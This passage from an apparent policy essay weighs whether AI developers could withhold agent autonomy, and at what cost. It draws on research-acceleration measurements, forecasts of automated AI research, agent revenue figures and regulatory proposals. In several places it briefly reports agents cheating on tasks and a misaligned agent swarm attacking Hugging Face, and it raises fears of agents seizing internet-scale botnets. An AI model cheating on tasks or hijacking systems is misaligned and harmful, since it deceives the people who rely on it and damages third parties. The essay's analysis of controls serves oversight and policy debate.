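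Amdahl's law explains how AI could write most of the code without changing the overall pace much. If writing code is 20% of the work, doing it instantly would make the work as a whole only 1.25 times as fast. Google's researchers may also have used agents less than Anthropic's did, or the two companies may have measured progress differently.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, later called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). His remark is hard to reconcile with the October finding. AI may have started to help much more in the meantime, or he may have meant the same partial automation that the October report described. The report deserves more weight than an interview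 remark because it is based on measurements.

In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve improved AI training with very little autonomy. It puts Gemini models inside a fixed search program. An engineer supplies working code and a second program that scores any change to it. The search program gives the models some of the best versions so far to modify, runs each new version and keeps those that score well. The models do not choose the problem or the test, and engineers decide whether to use the resulting code.

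Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had made one operation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that operation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and simplified a circuit for one of the company's AI chips.

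These gains are small, but they save a lot of money at Google's scale, and achieving them did not require an agent with open-ended goals. METR (2026) cautions that such reports favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. The method also requires a score that a computer can calculate by itself, so it is better suited to speeding up code than to choosing a research direction.

A rule that requires approval only for changes outside a sealed environment would let AlphaEvolve's search run for as long as its owner liked. It would also let a far more capable agent run thousands of training experiments on a sealed cluster. Such a rule would protect other people's computers but do very little to slow self-improvement.

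### Ideas and labour in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has better records of who contributes what. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight standard chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) classified the records in April, with help from Claude Code, by how original each idea was and where it came from.

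Original ideas contributed least to the speed-up. Techniques that participants took straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques they adapted contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. One participant got a 30% speed-up essentially by switching to a newly released library. Still, developers of large models such as Kimi K2 adopted the most important invention, a training method called Muon.

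Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a person. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, though one agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. Recent human records look much the same, so METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas. METR also could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed, so the records cannot show whether AI supplied ideas or labour.

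Interviews with two of the most active human participants suggest that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, and The Decoder reports that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A reasoning model could save many of those hours without launching any experiments, if it could recognise bad ideas before anyone tested them.

In July, METR published the results of agents working alone on the speedrun. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did, but once the budget passed a few thousand dollars, if not sooner, people achieved more for the same money. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to expensive chips, which they probably used wastefully. METR concluded that autonomous work was not having a dramatic effect on the speedrun. It left open whether people working with agents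 would do much better than either alone.

That conclusion may already be out of date. In newer tests by the AI company Prime Intellect, which count training steps instead of minutes, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap between a baseline and the human record, and Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% in 8.7 days. METR's earlier warning applies here too: a model that has already read about people's later solutions will look more inventive than it is.

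### Better ideas or faster experiments

Withholding autonomy would slow self-improvement a great deal if researchers are held back by launching and repairing experiments, but much less if they mainly lack good ideas. Progress in a month is roughly the number of experiments, times the share that succeed, times the average gain from a success. Amdahl's law covers only the number of experiments. If the reasoning model in the table, with its speed-up of 1.6, also doubled the share of experiments that succeed, the developer would make progress about 3.1 times as fast. That is close to the 3.6 it would get from an agent with no better ideas than people have.

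Cotra's model allows for this kind of substitution. She treats software progress as depending about equally on research labour L and computing power for experiments E:

rate of progress ∝ √(L × E).

If AI made labour ten times as productive and E stayed the same, progress would be about 3.2 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if half the work were experiments that AI could not speed up, the same gain would make progress only 1.8 times as fast. The results differ because the two formulas make different assumptions about how far careful thought can replace experiments.

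Cotra uses her version to work back from METR's result. Overall progress also depends on growth in training compute, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress on its own. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold gain in labour. She raises this to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

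Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this kind of reasoning overstates AI's contribution. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli accounts for this using a similar formula, with labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45, and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Experiments can take a growing share of a company's computers while training grows at its usual rate, so METR's confidence about training compute does not rule out this explanation. If Tadepalli is right, limiting computing power for research would slow progress whether a person or an agent launched the experiments.

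Most of the speed-up in the NanoGPT records came from existing techniques, which a model that has read the whole literature could suggest without acting. But making a borrowed technique work takes repeated trials, and an agent saves the most time on those. Anthropic's output also stayed flat in the years when staff copied and pasted from models, which suggests that good suggestions help only so much when a person has to carry them out.

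### Forecasts of automated AI research

METR's assessment sharply changed the well-known forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research within a few years. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, at the time put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

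By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that such a system would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's assessment was their biggest reason. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

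Their other evidence points to similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from one company and METR's assessment of it. If AI caused only half of the doubling, its effect would be 1.4 rather than 1.7. Fitting the model to a smaller effect of 1.2 in May also moves the February date later. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so outsiders cannot tell how close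 researchers are to running short of computing power or of time to review AI's work.

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so their dates do not apply to a developer that withholds autonomy. As a rough calculation, suppose AI now makes research 1.7 times as fast, and half of that effect, on a logarithmic scale, comes from ideas, code and analysis that a model could supply without running anything. Withholding autonomy would then leave a speed-up of √1.7, or about 1.3, and progress that takes a year at the current speed would take nearly 16 months. The figure of one half is a guess, and the delay would grow as agents learned to do more of the work on their own.

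A delay that long would give people useful time for testing, but the model would still help build its successor. Preventing that would require a different restriction, such as Tadepalli's limit on computing power for research or Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

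## What restraint would cost and whether one developer can bear it alone

A developer that stopped selling agents would lose revenue and do research more slowly, and many of its customers would buy agents from another company instead. The developer could therefore lose a lot even if everyone else benefited only a little.

### What agents earn

The leading companies do not publish separate figures for agents and chat, so any estimate has to combine incomplete figures. Anthropic's are the most detailed, because it filed an IPO prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Customers who pay by usage supplied $13.06 billion of it and subscribers $3.22 billion, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the filing. This split does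 not separate agents from chat, because a customer who pays by usage may be running an agent or summarising documents, and a subscriber may spend all day with Claude Code.

Outside estimates of Claude Code's revenue give a rough minimum for what restraint would cost. In February, Anthropic put the product's revenue at over $2.5 billion a year, about 18% of the $14 billion annual rate that Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* gives for the whole company. By 10 August, the data tracker TickerTrends put Claude Code at $15.1 billion, according to 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a version of the same article, puts the company's total at about $65 billion at the end of July, which would make Claude Code's share about 23%.

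The true share for agents is probably higher, because other companies pay Anthropic to run Claude inside their own agents. Heavy agent users also spend far more than chat users. In the third quarter, employers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan paid an average of less than $75 a month for each user who did not use Claude Code. They paid about 20 times as much for each of the top 5% of Claude Code users. A heavy user who went back to chat might spend 95% less, though this compares the heaviest agent users with average chat users.

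*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. The table shows what Anthropic might lose by selling only a reasoning model. The estimate is based on a guess that customers would spend a fifth as much on that model as they had spent on agents.

| Agents' share of revenue | Agent revenue per year | Revenue lost per year |
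|---|---|---|
| 25% | $17 billion | $13 billion |
| 50% | $34 billion | $27 billion |
| 75% | $50 billion | $40 billion |

Profit would fall by less than revenue, because the company would no longer need to supply the large amount of computing power that agents use. Anthropic could survive such losses for a while. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand, and according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, its share sale in November raised another $81 billion. But Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about 12 years' revenue at the present rate, and would have to pay for much of it whether or not its customers used it.

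OpenAI's figures are less complete, because it has not said how much of its revenue comes from agents. Its annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August as demand for its agents rose sharply, according to Bloomberg's *Ingresos anualizados de OpenAI superan los US$40.000 millones antes de OPI* (2026). Its coding and office agents went from 10 million weekly users in July to about 20 million in late August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that the company's business sales doubled in the third quarter. A company that gave up its agents would clearly give up much of its growth.

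OpenAI's staff have made the same move from chatbots to agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that use by non-programmers grew 137-fold, but warns that every figure comes from OpenAI.

### What agents add for customers

Agents help programmers produce much more code, but the effect on finished products seems smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer merged per month, and ten months later the engineers had almost reached it.

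He et al. estimated how much of the rise came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracting the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, but took about nine months to double. Under the strictest controls, the gain was 50% rather than 100%. The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so the researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

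Because of the slow start, customers would lose more output by giving up agents the longer they have used them. A company in its first month of use would lose about a tenth of its output, while one in its tenth month might lose half.

The share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise. But each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Part of the gain may therefore depend on reviewers reading less carefully, so an approval rule that made them read properly would reduce the gain by more than the figures suggest.

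Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether the extra code became software that people use. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If the 30% figure held for a software company that makes 130 releases with AI, it would make 100 without it, so giving up AI altogether would lose it about 23% of its releases.

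Neither study compares agents with a strong reasoning model in a chat window. A customer who kept the reasoning model would presumably lose less than these figures, but nobody has measured how much less. Even a small advantage can make customers switch, because they compete with companies that have agents.

### Why one developer's restraint changes little

Suppose a developer supplies a share s of all agent use and stops, and a fraction r of that use moves to other suppliers. Total use then falls by

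s × (1 − r).

As an illustration, if the developer supplies 30% of agent use and 90% of its customers switch, total use falls by 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%. Customers seem ready to consider alternatives. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code's revenue grew by 5.2% and OpenAI's Codex by 20.8%, according to TickerTrends, though some of Codex's new users may never have used Claude.

Total use would fall much more if developers stopped together, because their customers would have fewer alternatives. Suppose developers with 90% of the market all stopped, and half of their customers' use moved to the remaining suppliers. Total use would fall by 45%, 15 times as much as when one developer stopped alone.

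Total use is also an imperfect measure of danger. If the restrained developer's agents were unusually well behaved, withdrawing them could make things worse. Suppose they handle 300 of every 1,000 tasks and cheat on 3 of them (1%). If 270 of those tasks move to an agent that cheats 4% of the time, that agent will cheat on about 11. Gray Swan found larger differences than that between leading models.

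Restraint could still delay the most capable agents, but usually by no more than the developer's lead. If its closest rival is three months behind, customers can buy an equally capable agent three months later. Restraint by a developer in second place would not cause any delay. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

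At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month delay would leave the best agent on sale with a time horizon of about 15 hours instead of 27. The delay would not accumulate from one model to the next, because once the rival had caught up, its progress would determine how fast the best available agent improved.

Rivals learn from the leader's agents. LIMI, for example, trained an open-weight model on 78 records of GPT-5 at work. Without a leading agent to imitate, rivals might need longer than the estimated three months to catch up. But the leader's former customers would be paying them, and they could spend that money on catching up sooner.

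In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve alignment. One company acting alone can't gain nearly that much time. All the American companies together might gain six to twelve months, which is the longest lead over China that Amodei thinks they usually have.

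### How close open-weight agents are

Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is also a rough guide to how far those models lag. But he heads a competing company, and his estimate covers Chinese developers in general rather than open-weight agents specifically.

At METR's doubling time, a lag of six months would put the best open-weight agents at a time horizon of about 8.5 hours, and a lag of twelve months would put them at about 2.7 hours. METR's earlier tests, which used different tasks, suggest slightly longer horizons, since Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about five hours a year ago. Open-weight agents can probably do tasks that take a skilled person several hours, but not yet tasks that take most of a week.

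No company can now withhold autonomy below that level. If a developer refused to sell a three-hour agent, its customers could download one instead, and no one would be monitoring that agent for misuse. Restraint by a leading developer only matters for abilities that open-weight agents still lack, and those will probably be downloadable within a year if the lag stays the same.

That also makes restraint risky for defenders. Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best protections against AI that criminals misuse or careless developers build. If the careful companies sold no agents, a hospital might have to defend its network with a reasoning model and a few engineers while its attackers used an open-weight agent. The developer could reduce this risk by supplying agents only to approved defenders, but then it would no longer be withholding autonomy from everyone.

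### The case for acting alone anyway

In the substitution example, every hour of agent use is equally dangerous. But if only the most capable agents can cause the worst outcomes, who builds those agents matters more than how many people use ordinary ones. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. A company that declined to build such agents would at least not be the first to cause that, and other developers would have a few months to learn from tests and smaller accidents.

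A company could also show that people will pay for a strong reasoner without autonomy. At present, a legislator who proposes limits on agents has to rely on the industry's claims about what those limits would cost. The company's sales figures would be better evidence, and its methods for separating reasoning from action could become the standard that regulators apply to other developers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how such an example might spread. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.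 But hosting a few evaluators costs little, and rivals would be much less likely to copy a company that had given up a quarter or more of its revenue, unless that company did well afterwards.

Restraint would also reduce legal risk. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A developer that sells only answers can still face lawsuits over bad advice, but not over its product breaking into systems by itself. A developer also cannot vouch for all its customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to Nolan. That is around $2 billion of its nine-month revenue of about $33 billion.

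Finally, some employees would prefer to work for a company that holds back. Anthropic told investors that staff might leave if they felt it was not living up to its safety values. In an October letter published by Transformer, Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies altogether.

### Influence over less careful developers

The usual reply is that a careful company that holds back loses influence to less careful ones. Anthropic has long justified its existence this way. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it describes its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Amodei adds that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, though he accepts that one further back still has some effect.

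Bengio rejects this reasoning. He writes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally, and he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely. The companies' argument is too convenient, because every developer can make it about the others and most of them must be wrong, but it may still hold for the most careful one. If that company's agents do cheat less, its leaving would have roughly the effect described in the earlier example, where 3 cheats became 11.

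The reply is strongest against leaving the frontier entirely. A company that kept improving its reasoning models would still have something to sell, attract good researchers and advise governments. It would lose the agent revenue that helps pay for training, and the chance to study its own best agents in use. It might keep some influence for years, but probably less each year if its rivals' agents were also speeding up their research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research.

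A company could keep most of its lead by withholding agents only from customers, but its own staff would then be using the most capable agents out of public view.

### A small test of going alone

Anthropic's recent decisions give some idea of how much restraint a leading company will exercise without its rivals. On 30 November, it announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable, though safety researchers may use it immediately.

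This is more than Mowshowitz expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do little alone beyond hosting evaluators. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem alarmed, but one morning's trading is poor evidence of what years of restraint would cost.

None of these steps withholds autonomy. Customers can still run Claude Code, and the 14-day rule would apply to a model that only gave researchers advice. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. They show that a leading company can bear a brief slowdown, which is much easier than giving up one of its main products.

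### Sharing the cost

If every developer faced the same limit, none would lose customers to the others by obeying it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories want to be able to slow the use of AI to build better AI, but they do not ask for limits on the agents that companies sell.

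Amodei took up the idea in September with a three-step plan. Companies would first let in outside evaluators, then agree on common limits with the help of democratic governments. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. He says that some cooperation between companies is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

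His November essay outlines a law with five parts, which Parekh summarises. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would have employee-like access.
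- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go further without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. The gap roughly measures how much more restraint the company will accept if its rivals must too. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow longer.

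Critics distrust the source of the plan. Karpf (2026), responding to the September version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

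The plan's details only partly support the charge of capture. Small competitors would be exempt, and a waiting period would bind the leader first, because it would usually be the first to have a much stronger model. But rules that slow everybody can also protect whoever is ahead, and a rich company can more easily pay for testing and evaluation. Karpf's objection is also weaker against a law that lets outsiders block models than against a voluntary agreement.

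The plan's chances have improved since the elections. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist. Bengio does not expect enough regulation in time.

The plan as outlined concerns the pace of AI development in general, so even if Congress passed all of it, it would not by itself hold back autonomy while letting reasoning advance. Legislators could make autonomy one of the capabilities that trigger a block, but otherwise measures aimed at autonomy would have to come from elsewhere.

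| Measure | Autonomy or pace? | Who would share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Pace, especially of automated AI research | Developers in every country that took part |
| Amodei's waiting period | Pace, whether or not the model acts alone | All frontier developers under the law |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Pace, unless legislators set a threshold for autonomy | All frontier developers under the law |
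| Ordinary liability for careless harm | Neither in particular | Careless developers and their insurers |
| Strict liability for autonomous systems | Autonomy | Developers of agents, and their customers through higher prices |
| Public funding for non-agentic AI | Autonomy | Taxpayers |
| Procurement that favours non-agentic AI | Autonomy | Public bodies that buy AI |

Strict liability, which Aguirre proposes for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, changes which product is worth selling. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns its developer $5 per task and does an average of $8 of damage to other people, while a reasoning model earns $2 and does 50 cents of damage. Without liability, the developer makes more from the agent. If the developer has to pay for the damage, it loses $3 per task on the agent and still makes $1.50 per task on the reasoning model.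 Its competitors in the same country face the same liability, so choosing the reasoning model does not put it at a disadvantage to them.

Liability works less well for the largest harms, because no company can pay out more than it has. Amodei puts the possible damage from a hostile network of agents at hundreds of billions of dollars, which could exceed Anthropic's cash. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers would cover, but an open-weight developer abroad might never pay.

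Governments can fund developers that have no agents to sell, as Canada and Germany are doing with LawZero. But their total commitment is a little over one day of Anthropic's revenue. That is enough to find out whether a non-agentic design works, but not to compensate a leading company for withdrawing its agents.

Governments could do more as customers. A health ministry that wants help designing trials could ask for a model that reads, calculates and drafts protocols in a sealed environment, and refuse bids that include autonomous action. If it needed an agent, it could require the agent to prioritize human control, as in Microsoft's draft code. Procurement could not cover the whole cost of restraint, because public bodies would have to spend $27 billion a year on reasoning models to replace the middle estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue. But a government could promise in advance to buy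 a fixed amount from any developer that met the standard, as donors have done to encourage new vaccines. A smaller company with no agent business to lose might find that offer attractive, and could build the product without waiting for the leading developers to agree.
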